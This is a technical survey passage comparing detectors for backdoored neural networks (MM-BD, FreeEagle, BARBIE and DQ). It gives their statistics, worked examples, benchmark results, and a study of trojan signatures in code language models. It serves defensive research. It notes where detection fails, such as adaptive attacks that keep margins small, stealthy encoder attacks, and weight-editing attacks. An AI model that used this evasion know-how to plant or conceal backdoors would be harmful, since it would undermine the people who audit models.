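The MM-BD paper compares its method with six other detectors, choosing the best threshold for each of them while keeping MM-BD's at 0.05. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse with extra constraints on the trigger. ABS looks for neurons that force the network to predict one class when they fire strongly. PT-RED searches for the smallest additive pattern that causes misclassification. TND is similar to DF-TND but uses a few images, and META trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored networks. The table gives the number of CIFAR-10 models for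 which each detector found the backdoor and identified the right target class, along with its false alarms.

| Detector | Clean images per class | Additive triggers (of 120) | Patches (of 120) | Blended patches (of 60) | Clean models flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 0 | 108 | 110 | 56 | 4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 10 | 78 | 107 | 21 | 13 |
| TABOR | 10 | 99 | 69 | 48 | 9 |
| ABS | 1 | 72 | 79 | 51 | 2 |
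| PT-RED | 100 | 117 | 23 | 33 | 7 |
| TND | 5 | 50 | 19 | 29 | 15 |
| META | Thousands | 46 | 68 | 49 | 8 |

MM-BD caught 274 of the 300 backdoored models, and the next best, TABOR, caught 216. PT-RED and Neural Cleanse did well on the trigger types they were designed to find and badly on others, while MM-BD did about equally well on all three trigger types. ABS had fewer false alarms than MM-BD. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Neural Cleanse, which was given ten images per class here but the whole training set in its original tests.

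MM-BD detected 147 of 150 backdoored models when every class except the target was a source class, but 127 of 150 when there was only one source class.

MM-BD flagged none of the 30 clean CIFAR-100 models and none of the ten clean TinyImageNet models. Both datasets have many more classes than CIFAR-10, so the absence of false alarms is consistent with the sample-size explanation. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, but MM-BD still flagged three of its 30 clean models. MM-BD caught nine of the ten backdoored TinyImageNet models. It had more trouble with the chessboard pattern, catching 22 of 30 models on traffic signs and 6 of 10 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues found that in a CIFAR-10 network, the chessboard produced activations only slightly larger than those from clean images, because it changes many neurons a little. That may be why its margin stands out less.

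On one RTX 3090 graphics card, MM-BD took an average of 27 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 50 seconds for ABS and 308 seconds for Neural Cleanse. META needed 32 hours, nearly all of it for training its own networks. For TinyImageNet, MM-BD took about 8 minutes, Neural Cleanse 3 hours and TND 15 hours.

The detector also worked on triggers that the rival methods were not designed for, catching all ten models with a warping trigger and eight of ten with a sample-specific one. Wang and colleagues point out that sample-specific triggers still resemble each other in the latent features.

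In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. MM-BD detected more of these attacks when the backdoor worked better. With 0.4% of the data poisoned, the trigger succeeded 11% of the time and MM-BD detected one of ten backdoored models. With 1.5% poisoned, the trigger succeeded 65% of the time and MM-BD detected six. With 25% poisoned, the trigger succeeded 94% of the time and MM-BD detected all ten.

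MM-BD detected all ten backdoored speech-command models and flagged none of the ten clean ones. On 3D point clouds, it detected seven of ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. It could fail against an attacker who fine-tunes the model to keep the target class's margin small.

### Results from other groups

Tests on other networks were less favourable. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared MM-BD with a new detector under seven attacks, using 20 models for each. MM-BD's average AUC was 0.86 for a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 0.74 for a MobileNet on traffic signs and 0.70 for a deeper ResNet on CIFAR-100. For a vision transformer it was 0.21, far below chance, which means MM-BD generally rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse scored 0.87 on the same transformers.

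*ArcGen* (2025), which presents a rival detector trained on example networks, reports a similar pattern. Against patch triggers on CIFAR-10, MM-BD had an AUC of 0.94 with ResNet-18, 0.58 with MobileNetV2 and 0.45 with EfficientNet-B0. On three vision transformers, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53. MM-BD's original experiments covered only a few convolutional networks. Yu and colleagues also criticise this limit in the DFBScanner paper, where MM-BD performs about as well as FreeEagle.

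Results conflict more sharply for attacks with few source classes. Wang and colleagues detected 27 of 30 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with a noise patch and one source class. Su and colleagues, also using patch triggers on CIFAR-10, got a perfect AUC when all classes were sources, but 0.57 with five, 0.006 with two and 0.08 with one. The two groups used similar networks, so the difference probably comes from how they trained and poisoned them. Until someone finds the cause, the claim that MM-BD works for any number of source classes is doubtful.

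The statistic also depends on having a fine-grained score for each class. Spiking neural networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses, have no logits, and the nearest equivalent is the rate at which each output neuron fires. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, ran MM-BD on firing rates and detected 26 of 90 backdoored models. They detected 88 of 90 when they kept the maximum margin and the Gamma test but replaced the firing rate with the average charge that builds up in the output neurons. False alarms on clean models rose from two in 30 to four in 30.

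### Wide margins without an attacker

MM-BD measures overfitting, which can have causes other than a poisoned training set. A network trained on far more images of trucks than of any other class can become overconfident about trucks. Wang and colleagues tested this on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images for each of nine classes and a growing number of truck images. MM-BD raised no false alarm when the surplus was moderate, but it did when the surplus was severe. Wang and colleagues suspect that uneven class sizes also explain its false alarms on the traffic-sign dataset.

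The MM-BD paper argues that anyone training on imbalanced data usually corrects for it by sampling the rare classes more often, and that a severe imbalance harms the classifier anyway. To check whether MM-BD merely detects the extra images that poisoning adds to the target class, the paper also tests a backdoored model trained on a poisoned dataset with exactly 4,000 images per class. The p-value was still 2.7 × 10⁻⁷.

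That experiment shows that a backdoor widens the margin by itself, but it doesn't help a defender who has flagged a model and can't see how its maker sampled the data. In the 2023 follow-up, Wang and colleagues note that harmless overfitting lowers accuracy on clean images while a successful backdoor doesn't, which could help the defender tell the two apart. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, ordinary training reached 73% accuracy, compared with 93% on balanced data. However, checking accuracy requires labelled images, which the MM-BD defender doesn't have.

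A clean model can even be trained to have a wide margin. Wang and colleagues trained one without any trigger by adding a loss term that rewarded a large margin for one class. Its accuracy was normal, but MM-BD flagged it as backdoored with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. They respond that no honest developer would train a model this way.

Wang and colleagues have no such answer for what they call intrinsic backdoors. If the pictures of a real class all share a nearly identical feature, the network can overfit to it as it would to a trigger. They suggest that this explains the weaker results on point clouds, and describe telling intrinsic backdoors from planted ones as an open problem.

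Such weaknesses seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) finds natural counterparts of several planted backdoors, including patches, in models trained on clean data. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI programme had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones and caused many false alarms. Those figures don't show how often MM-BD would be fooled. They cover detectors in general, and some natural backdoors arise because two classes look alike, which needn't give either class a wide margin.

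*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025), which shares two authors with MM-BD, addresses two cases in which MM-BD can miss a backdoor. A clean class's margin comes entirely from its own features, while the target's comes from its own features and the trigger. A clean class with very distinctive features can therefore have a margin as large as the target's, and a weakly planted trigger may add too little to the target's margin to stand out. The paper changes the search to penalise inputs whose latent features resemble those of real images of the class. This should remove most of a clean class's margin but keep the part of the target's margin that comes from the trigger. The method is no longer data-free, because the defender needs a small set of clean examples from every class to measure the latent features of real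 images.

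## FreeEagle and BARBIE: searching only the later layers

Every step of an MM-BD search runs through the whole network, from the pixels to the logits and back. FreeEagle (2023) and BARBIE (2025) also run a gradient search for every class without using any images, but they cut the network at a middle layer and search for activations to feed into the later layers. They examine how those layers treat the features of one class compared with those of another, and don't try to rebuild the trigger.

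### What the cut gains

A trigger of any form changes some of the activations by the middle of the network, so a detector that starts there doesn't need to assume what the trigger looks like in a picture. FeatureRE uses the same idea, but it needs real pictures to produce the activations and still searches them for the trigger's values.

Fu and colleagues argue that the cut also shrinks the search space, which makes the results more stable. But the number of values to adjust doesn't always fall. In a standard VGG-16, 4,096 activations enter the eighth layer, more than the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The cut more reliably shortens the search by leaving the gradient about half as many layers to cross.

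Searching only the later layers leaves the front layers unexamined. If an attacker trained the front layers to turn a triggered stop sign into the features of an ordinary speed-limit sign, the later layers could be entirely clean. FreeEagle therefore puts the cut well away from the output. The cut can't be too close to the input either, because the front layers need enough depth to extract the trigger's features. Fu and colleagues recommend the middle of the network for models with up to 30 layers and roughly the tenth layer for deeper ones. In VGG-16 the cut comes just before layer 8, so the search covers layers 8 to 16.

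### FreeEagle, step by step

Let f be the later part of the network, including the softmax. For each class c, FreeEagle starts with a random vector v at the cut and solves

minimise over v: ℓ(c, f(v)) + λ·‖v‖

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for class c, ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and λ is 0.005. If the layer before the cut ends in a ReLU, real activations there can't be negative, so FreeEagle resets any negative entry of v to zero after each step. It runs the search twice per class and averages the two results.

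The averaged vector is a dummy that stands in for the features of a typical picture of class c. Real pictures vary in how clearly they show the features of their class, so they are an uneven basis for comparison. Dummies vary less in quality because the search for each one runs until it converges.

FreeEagle then feeds each dummy through the later layers and records the probability of every class. The dummy for "stop" gets nearly all its probability on "stop", but in a backdoored network, more of the small remainder should go to the target class. Fu and colleagues reason that the later layers must prioritize the trigger's features over those of the source classes, so training strengthens the influence of the trigger's features and weakens that of the source features. The differences in probability are tiny, such as 0.01 against 0.00001, but large enough to detect.

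The gradient rule for the final layer suggests another reason. Training on poisoned stop signs adds both stop-sign and trigger features to the speed-limit row. Training on clean stop signs subtracts stop-sign features from that row, but some may remain.

The probabilities form a matrix with one row for each dummy and one column for each class that receives probability. FreeEagle sets the diagonal to zero, averages each column and computes

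M = (max − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

Here max is the largest column average, and Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of all the column averages. A high M means one class receives far more stray probability than the others.

With 43 traffic signs, FreeEagle needs only 86 searches to cover every pair of source and target, compared with 1,806 for Neural Cleanse.

### A matrix of five traffic signs

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier with five classes has a backdoor that makes it classify any sign as a speed limit. The table gives invented probabilities in thousandths, with the diagonal already set to zero.

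| Dummy | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Yield | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Speed limit | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Warning | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Yield | 2 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No entry | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column average | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The first quartile of the column averages is 1.2 and the third is 1.6, so M = (8.0 − 1.6) / (1.6 − 1.2) = 16. "Speed limit" has the largest column average, and FreeEagle identifies it as the target.

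If the attacker poisoned only stop signs, the 9 in the top row stays, but the other entries in the speed-limit column fall to, say, 2, 1 and 1. The column average drops to 2.6 and M to 2.5. FreeEagle can still detect a class-specific backdoor, but averaging the column weakens the evidence, more so when there are more classes.

### Why a very low score is also suspicious

When two classes look alike, such as cats and dogs, even a clean network assigns some probability to each when given the other, which raises the average of the "cat" column.

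If a clean model has column averages of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and, for "cat", 2.0, its score is (2.0 − 1.6) / (1.6 − 1.2) = 1. Suppose a weak backdoor raises the fourth class's average from 1.6 to 1.9. The third quartile also rises to 1.9, and the score falls to (2.0 − 1.9) / (1.9 − 1.2), or about 0.14. The backdoor makes the model look less suspicious because the average for "cat" is no longer far above the next highest.

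FreeEagle handles this by measuring how far a model's score lies from the score of a typical clean model:

M′ = |M − M_const|

Fu and colleagues set M_const to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale images such as MNIST digits. In the example, the clean model has an M′ of 0, the weakly backdoored model has 0.86, and the traffic-sign network has 15.

Even with this correction, a colour-image model with an abnormally low score can't have an M′ above 1.0, because M can't be negative. To catch such models, the threshold must be below 1.0, and then FreeEagle also flags every clean model with an M of 2 or more. FreeEagle also names the wrong target in this case. In the example, "cat" still has the largest column average, although the target is another class.

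### FreeEagle's results

Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle, Neural Cleanse and DF-TND on the same models and set their thresholds in the same way. The table gives the TPR, and the FPR was between 0.01 and 0.05.

| Data and network | Classes | Patch, all-to-one | Blended, all-to-one | Filter, all-to-one | Patch, class-specific | Blended, class-specific | Filter, class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
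| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 43 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| MNIST, seven-layer network | 10 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

FreeEagle detected all-to-one patches on traffic signs with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.03. Its biggest advantage was on class-specific backdoors, where its TPR ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 and Neural Cleanse's never exceeded 0.33.

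Blended triggers were harder for FreeEagle to detect than patches. For all-to-one blended triggers on CIFAR-10, its TPR was 0.73 and its FPR was 0.04. Fu and colleagues suggest that a small patch affects few neurons in the later layers, so each must form a strong link to the target class, while a blended pattern covers the whole image and can spread its effect over many neurons. ANP detected all-to-one blended triggers better than FreeEagle on three of the four datasets, but it needs labelled images to measure how much accuracy a network loses after perturbing its neurons.

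FreeEagle also detected 62% of the models with the green-meadow trigger and 86% of those with a composite trigger, both at an FPR of 0.05. ANP detected 90% of the models with a composite trigger but only 10% of those with the green-meadow trigger.

When Fu and colleagues pooled all the models and used a single threshold, FreeEagle had a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0.04, and ANP had the next-highest TPR at 0.33. FreeEagle's pooled TPR is lower than every figure in the table, so a few difficult attacks can't account for the whole drop. Much of it probably comes from the shared threshold, since scores that are normal for one network may be unusual for another. The maintainer of a model-sharing site would know the network's architecture but not the type of attack, so they could probably expect a result between the pooled figure and those in the table.

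FreeEagle took 18 seconds per model on MNIST, 81 on CIFAR-10, 602 on the ImageNet subset and 1,058 on traffic signs, using an RTX 3090 graphics card. Neural Cleanse took between 32 minutes and 10 hours. DF-TND was faster than FreeEagle on all four datasets because it doesn't search class by class.

### Does it help to have more classes?

Fu and colleagues found that FreeEagle does better with more classes, and they attribute this to its outlier test. Quartiles calculated from 43 column averages are steadier than those calculated from ten, where a chance gap between two averages can easily change Q3 − Q1 and therefore the score.

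The results for all-to-one blended triggers fit this explanation, with a TPR of 0.99 for 43 classes, 0.86 for 20, and 0.73 and 0.81 for the two datasets with ten. But each dataset also had its own network, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the network.

Later tests in the BARBIE paper cast doubt on how well FreeEagle works on larger datasets. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, FreeEagle caught 99% of the models with an all-to-one patch but only 5% of those with a class-specific patch. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it caught none of either kind. Dilution may explain the class-specific failures, since a single source class contributes only one of the 100 or 200 entries in the target's column. But it can't explain the all-to-one failures on TinyImageNet, where almost every entry should be raised.

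FreeEagle is also weak when a network has very few classes. With two classes there are only two column averages, too few for quartiles to mean much. Fu and colleagues propose using the gap between the largest and smallest averages instead, but didn't test it. They add that labelled images are easier to collect when there are few classes, so a defender could use a detector such as ABS, which needs only one image per class.

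FreeEagle also separates clean and backdoored models less well if the attacker trained without data augmentation (typically random cropping, flipping and recolouring of training images), especially for class-specific backdoors. Fu and colleagues argue that leaving out augmentation also makes the backdoor less usable and the model less accurate.

### BARBIE: how much it takes to overturn a class

BARBIE, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, also starts at a middle layer. Instead of tracking stray probability, it mixes the latent vectors of two classes and measures how much of one it takes to change the prediction. This share is the relative competition score, or RCS. For latent vectors v_b and v_k of classes b and k,

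RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which f((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) predicts class k

A score of 0.7 means the mixture must be 70% v_k before the network predicts k, so v_b is hard to overturn. At a score of 0.1, 10% v_k is enough.

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign and a copy carrying a trigger that makes the network predict "turn right". When the triggered copy makes up most of the mixture, the network gives "turn right" a probability of 91%. Lowering the copy's share reduces that probability to 79%. The score is the share at which "stop" and "turn right" tie, in this case at 45% each.

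A simplified case shows what the score measures. Suppose the later layers are linear and only two classes compete. Class b leads by A logits on v_b, and class k leads by B on v_k. On the mixture, b's lead is (1 − β)A − βB, which reaches zero at

β = A / (A + B)

If "stop" leads by 6 on its own vector and "speed limit" leads by 4 on its own vector, the prediction changes at β = 0.6. If trigger features raise the lead of "speed limit" to 18, the prediction changes at β = 0.25. The score therefore depends on the ratio of the two leads. Multiplying every logit by ten would leave it unchanged but would multiply MM-BD's statistic by ten.

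Zhang and colleagues first calculated the scores with real pictures, using one clean and four backdoored VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the backdoored networks, they used triggered pictures in place of pictures of the target class. For each class b, they averaged RCS(b→k) over the other classes k to measure how hard b is to overturn. In the clean network, the two classes they used for comparison averaged 0.52 and 0.44.

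| Attack | Class with the unusual average | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one patch | Target | 0.65 |
| Class-specific patch | Source | 0.32 |
| Sample-specific trigger | Target | 0.17 |
| Adaptive-Patch | Target | 0.35 |

Adaptive-Patch is an attack that uses extra training samples to keep triggered pictures from separating from clean ones in the latent features.

A trigger that works on every picture dominates any features mixed with it, so the target class's average score is high. The average is low when the trigger was made for one picture, because it loses its effect when mixed with the features of others. In a class-specific attack, the source class stands out because the trigger easily overturns it. BARBIE therefore treats both unusually high and unusually low scores as signs of a backdoor.

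### Two latent vectors for each class

BARBIE has no pictures, so it has to find the latent vectors by gradient search. For each class k, it finds an ordinary vector by minimising ℓ(k, f(v)), which is FreeEagle's search without the penalty on length. In a backdoored network, the target class's ordinary vector mixes the class's real features with the trigger's.

To bring out the trigger's share, BARBIE also finds an isolated vector for each class:

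minimise over v: ℓ(k, f(v)) − (α / (m − 1)) · Σ ℓ(k′, f(v)), summed over every other class k′

where m is the number of classes. The second term rewards vectors that the network considers very unlikely to belong to any other class. Its purpose resembles that of MM-BD's margin, which also pushes the other classes down. Features that the target shares with similar classes should shrink, while the trigger's features, which point only to the target, should remain.

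BARBIE then computes RCS(b→k) for every pair, using the isolated vector for b and the ordinary vector for k. The isolated vectors help more on some datasets than on others. Without them, average TPR was 41% on CIFAR-10 and 64% on MNIST, but 92% on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and 99% on traffic signs.

### A boundary drawn from clean models

BARBIE turns the matrix of scores into a list of indicators. The list includes every score. For each class, it also includes the average score when the class's vector is overturned, the average when its vector does the overturning, and the difference between the two. Seven more indicators describe the matrix as a whole: the mean, mode, range, standard deviation, coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis. By this list, a ten-class model has 90 + 30 + 7 = 127 indicators.

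To set the boundary, Zhang and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each indicator across 60 clean models per dataset. A value outside its indicator's range counts as evidence of a backdoor. Unlike FreeEagle, this method does not require backdoored reference models.

The raw ranges are too narrow, and in the experiments they gave false alarms on 16% to 22% of clean models. A new clean model from the same source as the 60 reference models has a 2 in 61 chance, or about 3%, of falling outside the range of a given indicator. Its chance of falling outside at least one of the 127 ranges is higher, although the indicators' tendency to be correlated limits the increase.

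BARBIE therefore widens each range, adding more margin for indicators that vary more among clean models. This lowered the FPR to 2.3% on MNIST, 3.7% on CIFAR-10, 3.6% on ImageNette and 0.3% on traffic signs. However, the TPR, which was at least 95% for every attack with the raw ranges, dropped to 84% for class-specific blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

BARBIE also corrects for clean models in which some classes naturally have extreme scores. It averages the difference between ordinary and isolated vectors over all classes, keeps the larger entries, multiplies them by a small factor γ and adds the result to every ordinary vector. This evens out the scores of clean classes. Zhang and colleagues used the correction on ImageNette and traffic signs but set γ to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where clean models had no extreme scores and a large γ would have hidden the backdoors.

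### BARBIE's results

Zhang and colleagues tested 200 clean models per dataset and 200 backdoored models for each attack. The table shows the lowest and highest TPR across the four datasets. FreeEagle's thresholds came from both clean and backdoored models, and its FPR reached 11% in one case.

| Attack | BARBIE | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, all-to-one | 100% | 90–100% |
| Blended, all-to-one | 94–100% | 74–97% |
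| Filter, all-to-one | 91–100% | 78–100% |
| Patch, class-specific | 93–100% | 66–74% |
| Blended, class-specific | 84–100% | 71–77% |
| Filter, class-specific | 85–100% | 70–74% |
| Sample-specific, all-to-one | 100% | 18–98% |
| Sample-specific, all-to-all | 100% | 34–88% |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 97–100% | 57–98% |

FreeEagle's results here are close to those in its own paper. For example, it detected 74% of the backdoored models with all-to-one blended triggers on CIFAR-10, compared with 73% in the original paper. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies used the same four architectures on almost the same datasets.

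BARBIE also did well on all-to-all attacks because it compares the whole matrix with matrices from clean models instead of looking for one unusual class.

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, BARBIE's TPR was between 90% and 100%, with an FPR slightly above 5%. ABS did better on all-to-one patches on these datasets, detecting nearly every backdoored model with almost no false alarms. On DeiT, a vision transformer, BARBIE's TPR was 92% or more, and its FPR was at most 2.5%.

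The weakest results came from self-supervised learning, where an attacker plants the backdoor in an image encoder trained without labels and a user then trains a classifier on top of it. BARBIE caught at least 98% of the models attacked with BadEncoder, but for DRUPE, a stealthier attack, it caught only 74% on one task and 86% on another. FreeEagle caught no more than 47% in any of these tests.

These numbers depend on settings that a defender can't choose using clean models alone. On CIFAR-10, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increased the average TPR from 41% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 for most image classifiers, 0 for the transformers and 0.001 for self-supervised learning, where they also changed how BARBIE computes its indicators. With only clean models, a defender could measure false alarms at each setting but not missed backdoors, and so couldn't tell that 0.5 was better than 0.

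The boundary also becomes less reliable the more the reference models differ from the inspected one. In the HTell paper, Yu and colleagues found that BARBIE wrongly flagged 59% of the clean models in a more varied set, possibly because they had trained those models from different random starting points. In the DFBScanner paper, Yu and colleagues argue more generally that detectors that search the later layers still look for traces of particular triggers, and so generalise poorly to others.

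### Why BARBIE doesn't name the target

FreeEagle looks for one sign, a column with too much stray probability, and that column normally belongs to the target class. BARBIE's signs are harder to trace to a class. An unusually low average for "dog" could mean that dogs are the target of a sample-specific attack or the source of a class-specific one. With an all-to-one patch, the target's average is unusually high instead. Standard deviation and skewness describe the whole matrix, so an unusual value doesn't show which class is involved.

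A defender who knew the type of attack could often work out the target from the scores, but BARBIE assumes no such knowledge. It therefore reports only whether the model has a backdoor.

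## DQ: an outlier test on the average weight of each class

DQ reads only a network's final layer and never runs the network, whereas BARBIE and FreeEagle run a gradient search through the later half. DQ averages the weights in each class's row and checks whether the largest average is an outlier. If it is, DQ flags the model and names that class as the target. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, DQ averages ten rows of 512 numbers, then does two subtractions and a division.

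The method comes from *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, which Fields and colleagues presented at a computer vision workshop in 2021. The later name, DQ, refers to Dixon's Q-test, which the method uses to look for an outlier.

### How poisoned images raise the target's row

With learning rate η, one training step on an image with features h adds η(y_i − p_i)h to the final layer's row for class i. The factor y_i − p_i is positive only if the image's label is i. Over training, each row therefore accumulates positive multiples of the features of images labeled with its class and negative multiples of the features of all other images.

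If the yellow square is meant to work on every traffic sign, the images labelled "speed limit" include poisoned signs from all the other classes. Fields and colleagues point out that a small patch leaves most of the sign visible, so many of the original features still reach the final layer. Training on a poisoned stop sign adds η(1 − p_t)(h + δ) to the target's row, where δ is the shift the trigger causes. The target's row therefore accumulates positive multiples of features from every class, while each other row accumulates them only from its own class.

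When the latent features h come out of a ReLU, none of them is negative, so adding a positive multiple of them to a row can't lower any of its weights. One step changes the average weight of row i by η(y_i − p_i)m, where m is the average of the entries of h, so the average rises with every image labelled i and falls with every other image.

Take a network with three classes and three latent features. A poisoned stop sign has the features (2, 3, 1), where the 3 comes from the trigger. Early in training, the network still gives "stop" a probability of 0.90, "speed limit" 0.08 and "warning" 0.02, although the attacker's label is "speed limit". With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these effects:

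| Row | Factor y − p | Change in the three weights | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −0.90 | −0.180, −0.270, −0.090 | −0.180 |
| Speed limit | +0.92 | +0.184, +0.276, +0.092 | +0.184 |
| Warning | −0.02 | −0.004, −0.006, −0.002 | −0.004 |

The three changes in the average always add up to zero because the labels and the probabilities both sum to one, so the target's average can rise only if others fall. Where Fields and colleagues could compare a backdoored network with its clean counterpart, they found that the target's average had gone up and the others had gone down.

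The rule gives the direction of each step but not the total distance. Once the network gives the poisoned stop sign a probability of 0.98 for "speed limit", the factor shrinks from 0.92 to 0.02 and the row almost stops moving. Networks learn a fixed trigger quickly, so most poisoned images may contribute very little. Clean stop signs also move the speed-limit row in the opposite direction, since each one subtracts a small multiple of its features from it. Experiments are needed to show whether the target's average ends up far enough above the rest to stand out.

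Fields and colleagues also argue that the trigger has to overcome the lead that "stop" has over "speed limit" on a clean stop sign. That lead stays small if the target's row of weights has a large product with the features of every class, so they conclude that the target's weights should be unusually large overall.

This has a limit, because the network must still classify clean stop signs correctly. Ignoring biases, w_t·h can approach w_s·h, the score for "stop", but can't exceed it. The trigger's own term, w_t·δ, has to make up the remaining difference, and training can increase that term by raising only the few weights that multiply the trigger's features. If it raises 10 of 512 weights by 0.05 each, the row's average goes up by about 0.001. Training can also raise the target's bias, which DQ ignores. In later tests by Yu and colleagues with patch triggers, DQ caught every backdoored GoogLeNet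 but none of the backdoored PreActResNet-18 models.

### Triggers and networks outside the derivation

The derivation assumes a trigger that works on images of every class, and Fields and colleagues limit their claims to such triggers. In a class-specific attack that targets only stop signs, the speed-limit row accumulates positive multiples of features from two classes rather than from all classes. Training on the cover samples makes detection harder still, because it subtracts trigger features from that row.

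In an all-to-all attack, each row gathers positive multiples of the features of two classes, so no row is expected to stand out. In a clean-label attack, the target's row never receives the features of other classes, which removes the main reason to expect an outlier. The row's average weight can still rise if the trigger adds strongly to the latent features.

The derivation also assumes cross-entropy loss, which gives the gradient its simple form, and features that are never negative. Fields and colleagues say that both are true of the vast majority of common architectures and training methods, which was a fair description of image classifiers in 2021. But some attackers write new weights into a finished model without any training, and the gradient argument doesn't apply to those attacks.

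When some features are negative, a model can learn the trigger without raising the row's average. Suppose the poisoned stop sign in the example had the features (2, −3, 1). The same step would change the speed-limit row by +0.184, −0.276 and +0.092. The row's product with those features would go up, so the model would still learn the trigger, but the row's average wouldn't change because the three changes sum to zero.

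This may be why the signature didn't appear in classifiers built on language models of code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, tried to reproduce it with nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT, PLBART and several sizes of CodeT5, fine-tuned to decide whether a program is vulnerable or whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The trigger was either a renamed variable or a line of dead code, such as an assertion that is always true. In the vulnerability task, the trigger made the model label vulnerable code as safe.

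The outlier test can't work on these classifiers because each has only two classes. With two rows, the second-largest average is also the smallest, so DQ's statistic is always 1. Hussain and colleagues instead plotted the distribution of the weights in each row and checked whether the target class's curve lay to the right of the other class's. It didn't for any model, although the dead-code trigger worked at least 97% of the time on the code-comparison task.

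They suggest that the backdoor's effect spreads over more parameters because the code models are much larger than the image networks, or that the code models' triggers are stealthier and need smaller changes. One of their experiments counts against the first explanation. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier layer, so the backdoor had to be in that layer. With renamed variables as the trigger, the attack still worked more than 60% of the time, and the target class's weights still showed no clear shift.

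A mix of positive and negative latent features would explain both results. The code models are transformers, which contain normalisation layers, and Yu and colleagues observe in the HTell paper that such layers tend to produce features of both signs. Hussain and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Dixon's Q-test

Scientists use Dixon's test to decide whether to throw out an odd measurement. *The Q-test for the Outlying Data Point* (Dorfman, 2019), a handout for biology students, gives eight example readings: 25.1, 21.2, 27.5, 22.7, 23.8, 26.3, 40.6 and 22.9. The test divides the gap between the suspect value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. For 40.6, the ratio is (40.6 − 27.5) / (40.6 − 21.2), or 0.675. A gap that wide is unlikely among eight readings from the same source, so the student may discard the 40.6.

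DQ applies the test to the average weights of the rows. It looks only for an outlier at the top, since the derivation predicts that the target's average will be high:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose a model with eight classes has row averages of −12, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −5 and 9, in thousandths. The gap between the two largest averages is 9 − (−5) = 14 and the range is 9 − (−12) = 21, so Q = 14/21, or 0.67. Fields and colleagues give 0.468 as the cutoff for eight classes at 90% confidence. Q is well above that, so DQ flags the eighth class as the target.

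Q always lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if all the averages double or all rise by the same amount, so a defender can directly compare networks whose weights are on very different scales. This lets the defender use a published table instead of reference models.

The cutoff of 0.468 is stricter than Fields and colleagues say, because it comes from tables that allow for an outlier at either end, while DQ only checks the top. In *Critical values for six Dixon tests for outliers in normal samples*, Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz simulated samples from a normal distribution to find how often each value of Q occurs when there is no outlier. For an outlier at the top of eight values, they put the 90% cutoff at 0.398 and the 95% cutoff at 0.467. If the row averages of clean models were normally distributed, a threshold of 0.468 would flag about 5% of clean eight-class models, not 10%.

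The cutoffs fall as the number of classes grows, because a large gap below the highest value is less likely to arise by chance when there are more values.

| Classes | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.398 | 0.467 | 0.591 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.412 | 0.526 |
| 43 | 0.192 | 0.232 | 0.308 |
| 100 | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.250 |

Before Verma and Quiroz-Ruiz published their tables, the existing ones stopped at 30 values, too few even for the 43 classes of German traffic signs. Theirs stop at 100, so a defender with a 200-class TinyImageNet model or a face-recognition model with thousands of classes would have to run a new simulation.

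They also warn against using the test on samples that aren't normally distributed, and the row averages of a clean network may not be. The DQ team later took part in the TrojAI programme, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the method again in the programme's final report. They note that the natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets, and that a defender with many clean and backdoored models can use them to set a better threshold.

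### Two targets, or one very low row

Q depends on only three of the averages, so a single class can change it a lot. If the class with an average of −5 in the example were a second target with an average of 8, the gap at the top would be 9 − 8 = 1. Q would drop to 1/21, or about 0.05, because neither target would stand out from the other. Extra targets also weaken Neural Cleanse and MM-BD.

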